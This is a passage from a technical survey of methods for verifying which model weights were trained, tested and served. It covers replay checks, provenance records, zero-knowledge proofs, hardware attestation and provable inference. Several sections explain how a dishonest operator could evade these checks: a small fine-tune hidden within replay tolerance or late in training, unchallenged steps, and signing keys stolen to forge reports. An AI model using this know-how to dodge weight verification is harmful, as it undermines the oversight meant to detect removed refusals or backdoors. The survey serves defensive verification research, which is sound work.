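$$M(x, W) = \bar{L}_{\text{held out}}(W) - L(x, W),$$

where $L(x, W)$ is the model's error on $x$ and $\bar{L}_{\text{held out}}(W)$ its average error on text kept out of training. Suppose the prover reports that the model saw certain documents between checkpoints 6 and 7. If this is true, memorisation of those documents should jump at checkpoint 7 and then slowly fade. The verifier needs only about 1% of the documents and doesn't have to retrain anything, so it can test every segment. Choi and colleagues put the cost at 1.3% of the original training compute, plus the cost of replaying any segments that look suspicious.

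A training protocol can prevent the prover from choosing a convenient start by requiring it to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset and a short random number. Changing one character in one document changes both. A forger therefore can't design a batch of data to move the weights in a particular direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when the model reaches that batch.

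In experiments with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, different kinds of cheating left different traces:

| What the prover does | What the verifier can notice |
|---|---|
| Joins two separate runs together | A jump in the weights, and no lasting memory of the data before it |
| Invents checkpoints between real ones | No memorisation of the data declared for those segments |
| Skips part of the declared data | Too many declared documents without signs of memorisation |
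| Adds undeclared data | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by replaying the segment |

The last kind is the one that matters for a fine-tuning attack, and the hardest to catch. The verifier can't test for memorisation of documents it doesn't know about, so it has to rely on the size of the change. In the experiment, adding 5% of data from a different source to a single segment was enough to stand out, but each segment contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% was nearly 25 million. The ten short examples that removed refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo contain thousands of times fewer tokens.

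Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests miss modest additions confined to a few segments, as well as small changes to the weights that could plant a backdoor. Memorisation was also weaker near the end of training, when the updates shrink. A dishonest developer would probably put a secret fine-tune there, because little training remains that could undo it.

### Could a light fine-tune hide in the tolerance?

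A verifier who replays training has to accept small differences, and a fine-tuning attack may need only a small one. However, only someone who can change the weights before the developer commits to their final hash can hide a fine-tune this way, which in practice means the developer or an insider. After the commitment, the verifier compares hashes, which must match exactly, so the tolerance doesn't help an attacker who fine-tunes the model later.

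Suppose a developer finishes its declared run, lightly fine-tunes the weights and reports the result as the last checkpoint. The verifier replays the last segment and measures the distance to the reported weights. Let $n$ be the distance that hardware noise alone would cause and $c$ the distance that the secret fine-tune adds. With billions of weights, the two changes will usually point in almost unrelated directions, so the total distance is about

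$$\sqrt{n^2 + c^2}.$$

If the fine-tune moves the weights 0.3 times as far as the noise does, the total distance is only about 4% larger than the distance from noise alone. A verifier could easily miss this, because the noise varies from one replay to the next.

It is unclear whether a harmful fine-tune can be that small in practice. One rule of thumb from Jia and colleagues sets the tolerance at the average of a few training updates. The ten-example attack that removed many of Llama 2's refusals took only five updates. The comparison is rough because update size depends on the model and the step size. Only an experiment could settle the question, and until someone runs one, a successful replay is weak evidence that a developer left the model's refusals intact.

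Noise accumulates with every step, so the verifier can leave less room to hide a fine-tune by always replaying the end of the run from closely spaced checkpoints. Storage limits how many checkpoints the developer can keep. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights takes 810 gigabytes, so saving every step of a million-step run would take 810,000 terabytes. Saving only the last hundred steps would take 81 terabytes, which a large developer can afford. The developer could then hide the fine-tune earlier in the run, but the remaining training might undo some of it.

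### The cost of exact replay

The verifier needs a tolerance above zero because training isn't exactly repeatable, mostly due to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In the standard 64-bit format, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. GPUs, the chips that train most large models, divide long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU divide them differently. *Hawkeye* (2026), which looks at how an auditor could repeat a GPU's work on an ordinary processor, traces much of the mismatch to how specialised units inside GPUs add numbers.

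Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to get identical weights from different GPUs. The trainer calculates in higher precision than the model needs and rounds the result after each layer. Rounding removes most of the small numerical differences between GPUs, but one GPU may round a value near a rounding boundary up while another rounds it down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded these values, and the auditor rounds the same way when necessary.

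With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for a fine-tuned language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, but the trainer couldn't know in advance which ones, so the log for the language model took about 20 megabytes per step. Srivastava and colleagues had not yet adapted the method to training on many chips together, which all frontier training requires.

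Disputes are much easier to settle when repeating a training run reproduces its checkpoints exactly. The developer and the auditor each put the hashes of their checkpoints into a Merkle tree and compare roots. If the roots differ, they search for the first checkpoint on which they disagree, halving the range each time. This takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints, and a judge then has to repeat only the short stretch of training just before that checkpoint. But the auditor has to repeat the whole run first, and the developer has to trust the auditor with its data and weights.

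Exact replay adds less overhead when both sides use the same type of chip. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, give an overhead of 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Tensor parallelism, a common way to divide the work on each layer among several chips, is harder to make repeatable. Doing so with current software would reduce the bandwidth between those chips by 64–89%.

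Even when repeating a training segment exactly shows whether it matches the transcript, the verifier catches a hidden change only in the segments it repeats. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and the verifier picks ten at random, it has a 1% chance of choosing the one that contains a secret fine-tune.

### Signed provenance records

Signed records need much less computing than a replay, because someone documents the training as it happens. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* lists what such a record should cover: the versions of the data, code and supporting software, the main settings, the type of hardware, the start and end times, and the hash of the finished model. The signer binds these details to the model's hash, so the record doesn't apply to a different file or to a later fine-tune.

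As with the model signatures described earlier, the signature doesn't show that the record is true. A developer could secretly fine-tune a model, hash the result, list only the original data and sign the record. Records compiled after training have the same weakness. For example, ALOHA builds records for models on Hugging Face, a public model library, from the descriptions that came with them, so it can't detect an unreported training step.

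In *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), the training platform, rather than the developer, makes the record. Customers upload a dataset, a base model and their settings, but can't run their own code or log in to the machines. The platform trains the model with a fixed procedure, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting list, which it calls an AI bill of materials. Anyone can check the list with the platform's public key. In tests, the system reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files and added almost no delay.

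This approach limits how customers can train their models. The prototype supports only classification and regression in one software framework, TensorFlow, and its operators would have to vet any new training method before customers could use it. A frontier developer would find this hard to accept because its engineers keep changing their training code. Everyone also has to trust the operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. If a frontier developer ran one for its own models, others would still have to trust the developer's own claims.

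Other systems rely on secure hardware instead of a trusted operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe Atlas, which records training and later use inside an Intel secure enclave and writes the results to a log that nobody can alter. AICert uses a security chip that records which software a machine started, and ties the training settings, data hashes and final weights to that record. Such hardware could let developers use their own code and still get a trustworthy record. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that it adds cost, ties the developer to particular suppliers and depends on enclaves that have had security flaws.

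A verifier cannot tell from any of these records whether the training was harmless. If an attacker fine-tunes a model on a trusted platform, the record will correctly list the base model and the hash of the harmful dataset, but someone still has to obtain that dataset and recognise the danger. The record does make it much harder to deny that the fine-tuning took place.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

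A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it applied the declared procedure to the committed data, without revealing the data or the weights or asking anyone to trust the training platform. The main obstacle is the time it takes to compute the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems and reports that one of them, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving 78,000 steps, the length of the runs that Jia and colleagues used, would take more than two years.

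Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by proving a test result instead of the training. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't tune the model to the test. It then proves how well the committed model does on those questions. By adding up measurements of the main operations, they estimate that this takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a test of 512 tokens. The proof supports the evaluation claim in the chain but not the training claim. A developer could secretly fine-tune a model before committing to it, and a backdoor would go unnoticed unless the auditor's questions happened to trigger it.

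Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the training itself, at frontier scale. An earlier estimate, which they attribute to Baker and colleagues, put the overhead of such a proof at about $5 \times 10^5$. A training run that costs \$100 million would then cost around \$50 trillion. They believe that a different design could bring the developer's overhead down to about 2–10%. It would work as follows:

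1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the architecture, the data and the initial weights:

$$h = H\big(H(\text{architecture}) \,\|\, R(\text{data}) \,\|\, R(w_0)\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $R$ the root of a Merkle tree, $w_0$ the initial weights, and $\|$ means joining the values together.

2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The developer carries out one training step on them and proves that it followed the declared procedure. This ties the commitment to a computation that real machines performed.
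3. During training, the chips hash intermediate results at every step and publish the hashes in a chain. Network taps, which are devices that the auditor attaches to the connections between servers, separately hash the traffic. Without them, the developer could invent a consistent history of a run that never took place.
4. The auditor challenges randomly chosen steps after the record of them is final. The developer repeats the calculation, then proves that the results match the published hashes and follow from the declared operations.

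Most of the saving comes from keeping the training outside the proof system. GPUs repeat the challenged step, and the proof covers only a random sample of the results. If 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, a sample of 4,605 entries will miss all of them with a probability of

$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}.$$

This number applies only within a challenged step. If the auditor challenges 1,000 steps out of a million at random, a single false step, such as one where the developer swaps in fine-tuned weights, has a 99.9% chance of going unchallenged. Random challenges are therefore much better at detecting a run that differs from its declaration throughout than at detecting one brief intervention. The auditor can improve the odds by always challenging the last steps, for the same reason as in an ordinary replay.

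Most of the estimated overhead, the 1.6–8.2% mentioned above, comes from making the training exactly repeatable. Hashing the intermediate results is expected to add 0.5–1.5%, assuming better software than Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have now. Their current version adds 1.6–3.3%, which would bring the total to roughly 3–12%. That would still be a tiny fraction of the earlier estimate, but nobody has built the complete system.

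They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed verification chips. The schedule depends on progress on 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving backpropagation (the calculation that works out how to correct each weight) for a model with at least a million weights. They write that nobody has done this, which appears to conflict with Kaizen's result for 10.1 million weights, unless they mean a proof about the GPU's own rounded arithmetic. Earlier systems generally converted the model to a simpler number format first and so proved a slightly different calculation from the one the chips had performed.

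A working system could also enforce promises about a run. The developer could commit to a maximum amount of compute, and each proof would check the running total against that limit. The developer could also prove that a public classifier flags less than a given share of the training data as dangerous. This would help a verifier confirm that the developer had filtered out dangerous knowledge, although a check on a sample of the data could miss a small number of dangerous documents.

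### The stages after pre-training

The design covers only dense pre-training, in which the model uses every weight to process every token. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include several of the largest open-weight models. It doesn't yet cover training across several data centres, and the network taps can't capture traffic between chips in the same server.

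The restriction to pre-training is the most serious limit on using the proof against fine-tuning attacks. Safety training comes later, so the proof would cover only a base model that most users never see. The served weights would differ from that model for legitimate reasons, and a verifier couldn't tell from the difference alone whether the developer had stopped after the declared safety training or trained the model further.

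Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose pre-training because it is the simplest case, uses the largest share of training compute, and is the starting point for every later version of a model. This choice makes sense for enforcing compute limits, but a verifier who cares about refusals would also need evidence for every later stage.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, is a particular problem because the model produces much of its own data during training, so the developer can't commit to that data in advance. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their method for this reason, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list it as an open problem and note that the most capable models increasingly depend on it.

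## How can secure hardware show which weights are being served?

A verifier who knows the hash of the tested weights still can't see which file a distant server has loaded. Remote attestation lets the verifier check this without visiting the server or receiving the weights. The serving program runs in a secure enclave, where the machine's operator can't tamper with it. The program hashes the weights as it loads them, and the hardware signs a report containing this hash and the program's own hash.

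Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program and had too little memory for a large model. Newer processors with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP can protect a whole virtual machine, which is a complete operating system running as a guest on someone else's computer. NVIDIA has offered a similar protected mode on its GPUs since the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the processor encrypts the guest's memory with keys that the host computer never holds, and that the processor and GPU encrypt the traffic between them.

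### From the chip's key to the signed report

Attesting the weights on a model server takes eight steps:

1. The chip maker builds secret key material into each processor and certifies the matching public key. The operator's software can't read the secret.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents. As more software loads, the machine adds each new hash $m$ to a register that programs can extend but not rewrite:

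$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m).$$

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so altered software can't erase the trace it left when it loaded.

3. The serving program loads in the same way, and its hash goes into the record.
4. The virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report of its own and checks that the GPU is genuine and in protected mode. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, the serving program starts only if this check succeeds, so users don't have to check the GPU themselves.
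5. The serving program copies the weights $W$ into protected memory and hashes them.
6. The verifier sends a fresh random number $n$ as a challenge.
7. The hardware signs a report. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give the basic form, a signature over the hash of the code and the challenge. With the weights and a public key $pk$ created inside the enclave, it becomes

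$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(\text{code}),\, H(W),\, pk,\, n\big),$$

where $sk$ is the hardware's secret signing key.

8. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, confirms that $n$ is the number it sent, and compares the two hashes with the ones it expects.

In step 5, the program has to hash the copy of the weights it will use. If it hashed the file on disk and later read the file again, the operator could swap the weights in between.

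An operator could also run the declared model on one server, forward every challenge to it, and answer users' requests from another machine. To prevent this, the user encrypts each request with $pk$, the public key in the report, so only the enclave that produced the report can read the request.

### Where a fine-tuned file is caught

An altered weight file produces a different hash in step 5. In some designs, such as the one in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, the attested software contains the list of approved hashes and loads only files that match it. The verifier then needs to check only the hash of the software, but the developer has to issue a new software image for every new model. In other designs, the server can load any file and includes its hash in the report, so the verifier or the relying party has to reject the wrong model.

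A dishonest operator can try several ways around the check:

| What the operator does | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Puts fine-tuned weights on the server | The hash of the weights changes |
| Adds the altered file to the approved list | The hash of the software image changes |
| Rewrites the serving program to give the old hash | The hash of the program changes |
| Reuses a report from an honest server | The report contains an old challenge |
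| Serves the model outside the enclave | The server can't read requests encrypted for the enclave |

Hashing a large weight file is slow enough that it makes sense to do it once, when the server starts. The prototype of *PAL*M* took about 27 seconds to hash the 15-gigabyte file of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. At that rate, the 810-gigabyte file of a 405-billion-weight model would take about 25 minutes, although a server could hash several parts at once. After startup, the verifier relies on the enclave to keep outsiders from changing the weights, and on the serving program having no command that replaces them or adds an adapter without hashing the new weights.

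A report covers only the server that produced it. But if a user's software refuses to send requests without a valid report, the user has evidence about every answer they receive.

### What the verifier has to trust

The signature shows only that a key certified by the chip maker signed the report. The verifier must trust the processor and GPU makers not to certify false keys, and must also trust their firmware, the low-level software that runs the chips. When someone finds a flaw in the firmware, the maker releases an update and revokes the old version. The verifier must check for revocations, or it may accept reports from machines with known flaws.

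The verifier must also trust the serving program to hash the weights correctly. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that matching a program's hash doesn't show what the program does. If the source code is public and always builds into exactly the same file, the verifier can read the code, build it and compare the result with the attested hash. A developer that keeps its serving software secret can't offer this check.

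Imamura proposes using enclaves to inspect secret software. One enclave builds the program from its source code and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the hash of the finished program. Another runs analysis tools on the same source and signs the results along with the source hash. The verifier checks that the two source hashes match and that the server is running the finished program. The build and analysis tools must themselves be open to inspection, or the verifier would have to trust whoever wrote them.

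Imamura's prototype checked the syntax of a Python script inside an SGX enclave and searched it for common security mistakes. These checks are far from enough to establish that a large inference server hashes the weights it actually uses, so for now public code gives much better evidence.

Only the expected hash of the weights must still be taken on trust, since secure hardware can't supply it. An evaluator can prevent a swap after the tests by publishing a hash of the weights it tested.

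### Tying the weights to a test result

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for testing a model inside an enclave without showing the auditor its weights. The developer uploads encrypted weights and the auditor uploads an encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them.

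The serving enclave later downloads this record and hashes the weights the developer gives it. If the hashes differ, it stops. Otherwise, it returns each answer with a signed record of the model, the request, the answer and the audit score. The signed record covers the evaluation and serving claims for that answer, but it doesn't show that the test was a good one.

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on a CPU in an Amazon enclave, which had no GPU. They used 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The model generated 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave, 2.04 on a similar CPU without an enclave, and 202 on a GPU, so most of the slowdown came from the lack of a GPU rather than the enclave's protection. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU.

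To fit the model into memory, they rounded its weights to four bits each. Rounding changes the hash, so their protocol can also produce a signed record that the smaller file came from the original. They suggest that a developer could then serve the original and cite the smaller model's audit. That audit is weaker evidence about the original, because the rounded model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly and the original answered 58.9%. A verifier with enough hardware should insist on a test of the exact file the developer serves.

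Imamura applies the same idea to secret weights on an open-source server. An auditing enclave signs a statement that weights with a certain hash achieved a certain score on a test, for instance of resistance to malicious instructions. The serving program then reports the hash of the weights it has loaded, and the verifier looks up the score. Imamura warns that a developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so whoever relies on the result should choose the test in advance. The prototype did not test any model weights.

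### Evidence for single answers and for training

*Laminator* (2024) introduced hardware attestations of this kind for machine learning. To attest a single answer, the enclave signs hashes of the input, model and output. A user who receives a harmful answer can later prove which model produced it, even if the company has since replaced that model. *Laminator* used SGX and could run only small models, mostly classifiers. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* reports that attestation adds no more than 0.35% to training and evaluation time.

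*PAL*M* extends these attestations to language models by combining TDX with an H100. The largest model it tested had 8 billion weights. Attesting a fine-tuning run added at most 2.3% to the time, and the record covers the data, any adapter, and the model before and after fine-tuning. Attesting a single answer from the 8-billion-weight Llama model took nearly twice as long as generating it, because the prototype hashed the weights again each time. In a session of 50 questions, attestation added about 28 seconds to the 227 seconds the session took without it.

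Training data presents a further difficulty. A large dataset stays on a disk that the operator controls, and training reads it in random order, so the enclave can't simply hash it once at the start. *PAL*M* hashes each record $d_i$ together with its position $i$ as the training program reads it, and multiplies the results:

$$\mathrm{MSH}(D) = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q,$$

where $q$ is a large prime number. The product is the same whatever order the records come in, but it changes if the operator alters a record or moves it to a different position. This added 24 minutes to a 401-minute training run of GPT-2. Such a record could supply the training claim that the serving hash lacks, although *PAL*M* leaves training spread over many machines to future work.

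*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies attestation to AI agents, which use tools such as email and web services. An agent may consist of several models, and someone could fine-tune any of them. *KNOX* therefore records the hash of the weights behind each model call, whether the model plans the work, carries it out or judges whether an action is lawful. It adds every action to a chain of hashes, so removing or reordering an entry changes the final value. The hardware signs this value once for the whole run.

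The models had between 8 and 14 billion weights, and the attestation and checks added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the enclave's own overhead. The tools were simulated and returned placeholder answers. The experiments tested whether the system blocked forbidden actions, and did not include an operator who swaps the weights. They also show that the system can reliably record a wrong decision. When Gemma 3 12B carried out the tasks, the judging model let through about 18% of the unlawful disclosures.

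| Design | Hardware | Largest model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Laminator* | Intel SGX | Small classifiers and text models | At most 0.35% for training and evaluation |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Amazon enclave, no GPU | 8 billion weights, rounded to 4 bits | About 10% slower than a similar processor without an enclave |
| *PAL*M* | Intel TDX and one H100 | 8 billion weights | At most 2.3% for fine-tuning |
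| Imamura | Intel SGX | None (a Python script) | Not reported |
| Duddu and colleagues | Intel TDX and H100 | 14 billion weights | Less than 1% |

*PAL*M* and *KNOX* both compare a protected machine with and without the extra attestation, so their percentages don't include the slowdown from running in protected mode.

### Larger models and more chips

The small models in these prototypes don't reflect the current limits of the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that protected GPUs couldn't work together, which is no longer true. NVIDIA's current products differ in how many GPUs one protected environment can include:

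| System | GPUs in one environment | Protection between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 servers | 8, in a special mode | No encryption of the direct links |
| B200 and B300 servers | 8 | Encrypted links |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted links |

On the older servers, NVIDIA left the links between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance, though the attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches that connect them. The newer B200 and B300 servers encrypt these links. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* says the operator must assign all the GPUs on a server to one protected virtual machine. So the operator can't keep some of them outside the attested environment.

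Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight of them hold about 1,460 gigabytes. The 810-gigabyte model would take up a little over half of that. Many large models therefore fit into one attested server, although the server also needs memory for users' conversations.

Vera Rubin extends the environment to a full rack. According to VentureBeat, it is the first system of its size to encrypt the connections among all of its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that it has entered production with hardware attestation. Checking so many parts is harder than checking one chip, since a single unprotected switch could expose the traffic. The challenges listed in a June 2026 talk on NVIDIA's attestation system at the Confidential Computing Summit still included attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches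 as one system.

Protected mode now reduces speed only slightly if the operator sets it up well. Asad and Grunseid compared runs with the protection on and off on one server with eight B200s, using models with up to 397 billion weights. They found that it reduced speed by about 1–3% for answering requests and 10–13% for training. Serving software that hadn't been adapted for protected mode lost 30–40% of its speed.

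The GPU calculates as fast in protected mode as outside it, and the delay comes from encrypted communication. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. A simulated language model step that sent 181 separate commands took 2.4 times as long in protected mode, but bundling the commands reduced the slowdown to 4%. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results over encrypted links.

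Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. NVIDIA gives a similar figure for its own products, up to 98% of normal speed, but an independent test would be more convincing. Asad and Grunseid also assumed the hardware was secure and did not measure how long attestation takes. *EnclaveX* (2026) suggests that attestation time isn't much of an obstacle, since attesting the application as well added only about 1% to the time needed to attest the processor and GPU.

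### How far providers use it

The largest providers don't yet offer this evidence. In September 2026, Ansari reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock all lacked attested inference at the interface customers use to send requests. The survey used the companies' documentation from 22 May 2026, so it doesn't cover later launches.

Two of these companies already sell the necessary components. Google rents out protected virtual machines and runs an attestation service, and Amazon sells the enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues used. Neither company connects these components to its public model interface. Ansari concludes that the providers' product decisions are delaying attested inference, and that a regulator could require it within two to three years. Anthropic and Pattern Labs wrote a 2025 report on confidential inference, which *PAL*M* cites, so Anthropic has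 at least studied the idea.

Smaller companies can rent out similar hardware. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* reports that Corvex put protected B200 servers into production in March 2026. A customer could run attested inference on such servers, but would still need serving software that hashes the weights. Vendors promote the hardware mainly for keeping data and models secret. A service advertised as "confidential" may therefore prove that it protects users' prompts without proving which model answers them.

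Open-weight models, which users could run themselves, are the easiest to attest. Anyone can download the published file and compute the expected hash, and a host can use open-source serving software that outsiders can inspect. Closed models, which users can reach only through a company's servers, are the hardest to attest because users need an evaluator to vouch for the hash.

### When the operator owns the machine

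Enclaves protect against an operator who controls the software, but the usual security model assumes that nobody attacks the hardware physically. *PAL*M* and *KNOX* both exclude such attacks. Imamura describes a recent physical attack, TEE.fail, in which researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept traffic between the processor and its memory and extract signing keys from current machines.

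An operator with a stolen key can sign a report containing the hash of the tested weights while serving any model. It doesn't even need to run an enclave. The signature is genuine and the hashes match, so the verifier can't detect the fraud from the report. This attack undermines the assumption by Schnabl and colleagues that memory encryption would stop physical attackers.

Side-channel attacks infer secrets from a program's effects on the machine, such as its timing or memory use. Duddu and colleagues warn that an operator could use them to infer the weights or users' requests. Such a leak mainly threatens secrecy, because learning the weights doesn't change which ones the server uses. But if the attack reveals a signing key, the operator can forge reports, as it could after a physical attack.

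How much this matters depends on who might alter the model. An intruder who breaks in over the internet, or an employee who can't enter the machine room, still has to get past the hash check. A developer that runs its own data centre can open its servers at any time, so a signed report from those machines is fairly weak evidence unless someone else controls access to them.

Imamura proposes housing auditing enclaves with a neutral host, such as a cloud company that keeps its customers out of its buildings. The same arrangement could work for serving. But the host must be neutral in practice, which is doubtful if it has invested in the developer or serves its own models from the same machines.

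Inspection is another option. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. Seals on a server don't stop a developer from opening it, but a broken seal shows an inspector that it may have been opened. This can deter a developer that would cheat only if it expected to get away with it.

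Random inspections alone can miss tampering, because an operator could use one stolen key to sign reports for a whole fleet. If the operator has opened one server out of 1,000 to steal its key, and inspectors examine 100, they have a 10% chance of including that server. The verifier can improve these odds by registering every chip and limiting how many requests can be attested with each key. A dishonest operator would then have to open many servers to cover all its traffic, and inspectors would be more likely to find one.

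Chip makers can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft. They can also strengthen the hardware against physical attacks. Duddu and colleagues say that *KNOX*'s guarantees would apply once manufacturers add defences against memory interception. Such defences may require new chips, which would leave existing servers exposed for years.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. A forger would then have to defeat every system that the verifier checks, but the weights would be at greater risk of theft because an attacker could steal them by breaking any one system. Even with such measures, it would be hard to make sure that a state running its own servers kept its commitments. Ansari's September survey rated none of its 20 mechanisms, including attested inference, as adequate against a highly capable state.

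## Can the served model be checked from its outputs or computation records?

An operator who extracts a chip's signing key can forge hardware reports, so a verifier who doesn't trust the operator's machines needs evidence that doesn't depend on those machines. A server can prove mathematically that the committed weights produced an answer, or it can record its calculations and let the verifier check some of them. If the server won't cooperate, the verifier can still study its answers. Proofs reveal any change to the weights, however small. The other two methods need less computation and work well against a provider that saves money by serving a much smaller model, but there is far less evidence that they can detect a lightly fine-tuned copy.

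### Proofs that the committed weights produced an answer

The server first publishes a commitment to its weights $W$. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it then proves that

$$y = F(W, x, r),$$

where $F$ is the model's calculation and $r$ a random seed that settles its choices between possible next tokens. The server must not pick the seed, or it could keep trying seeds until the model gave an answer it liked. A proof of training has to deal with a run of perhaps a million steps, whereas this one covers a single answer.

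Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Suppose a server claims that $AB = C$, where each matrix has $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Repeating the multiplication the usual way takes about $n^3$ steps. A verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers $v$ and check that

$$A(Bv) = Cv,$$

which takes about $3n^2$. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime $p$, a wrong $C$ passes with a probability of at most $1/p$. Sumcheck, a protocol in many modern proof systems, develops this idea so that the verifier needs neither the matrices nor the results in between. The checks run backwards through the model. Each one reduces a claim about a layer's output to a claim about its input, until only the prompt and the committed weights remain.

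*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses the prime $p = 2{,}130{,}706{,}433$, which is small enough for fast arithmetic on a GPU. But with a prime this small, a server could falsify a result by adding $p$ to it and still satisfy the equation, because the remainder doesn't change. *Sable* therefore also proves that every intermediate value stays too small for this to happen.

These proofs also need exact whole-number arithmetic, while servers normally use rounded decimals whose results vary with the hardware. The developer therefore has to convert the model to whole numbers and serve the converted version. Solberg's conversion of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, has the same top-ranked next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Two converted Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.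 Evaluators should still test the converted version, because that is what users get.

The computation needed for proofs has fallen sharply very recently. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. As late as March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), put the usual overhead of such proofs at 1,000 times the original computation or more. In November, two systems, Sable and FlashProve, brought it below 100 times. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion for each token.

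| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion weights | 32 billion | 400 billion |
| Proving speed | Under 15 minutes per pass | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 110 tokens a second |
| Time compared with ordinary inference | Not given | 41–50 times | 72–94 times |
| Size of a proof | 183 kB (7 billion weights) | 141 MB | 19 MB |
| Time to check it | 2.4 seconds (7 billion weights) | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
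| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No | Yes |

Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that FlashProve needs only one H100 because it loads the weights from host memory a few layers at a time. It reaches its top speed by proving requests in batches after the server has answered them. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) gives a speed of 17 tokens a second for a single request. Solberg estimates that a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, which is affordable for an audit or a sensitive decision but too expensive for everyday chat.

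Both systems can tell a lightly fine-tuned copy from the original. A server that changes one weight or adds an adapter no longer runs the committed calculation, so it has practically no chance of producing a valid proof for any answer the change alters. Solberg puts the chance of a false proof in Sable at $2^{-103}$, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The guarantee applies only to the tokens the proof covers. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers only the most likely next token after a window of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but it doesn't require each to be the model's first choice. A fine-tuned model could therefore pass if the original might plausibly have chosen each of its tokens. FlashProve also can't show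 that the server sent the complete reply.

FlashProve has the advantage when the weights are secret. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, whose commitment anyone can recompute from the published file. With FlashProve, an evaluator could demand a proof for every answer during a safety test, and users could later demand proofs against the same commitment. This would link the tested model to the served one without anyone outside the company holding the weights. Chan and colleagues thought this almost impossible in 2023. One commitment covers about 16 million requests. After that, the company has to publish another, and outsiders need evidence that both commit to the same weights.

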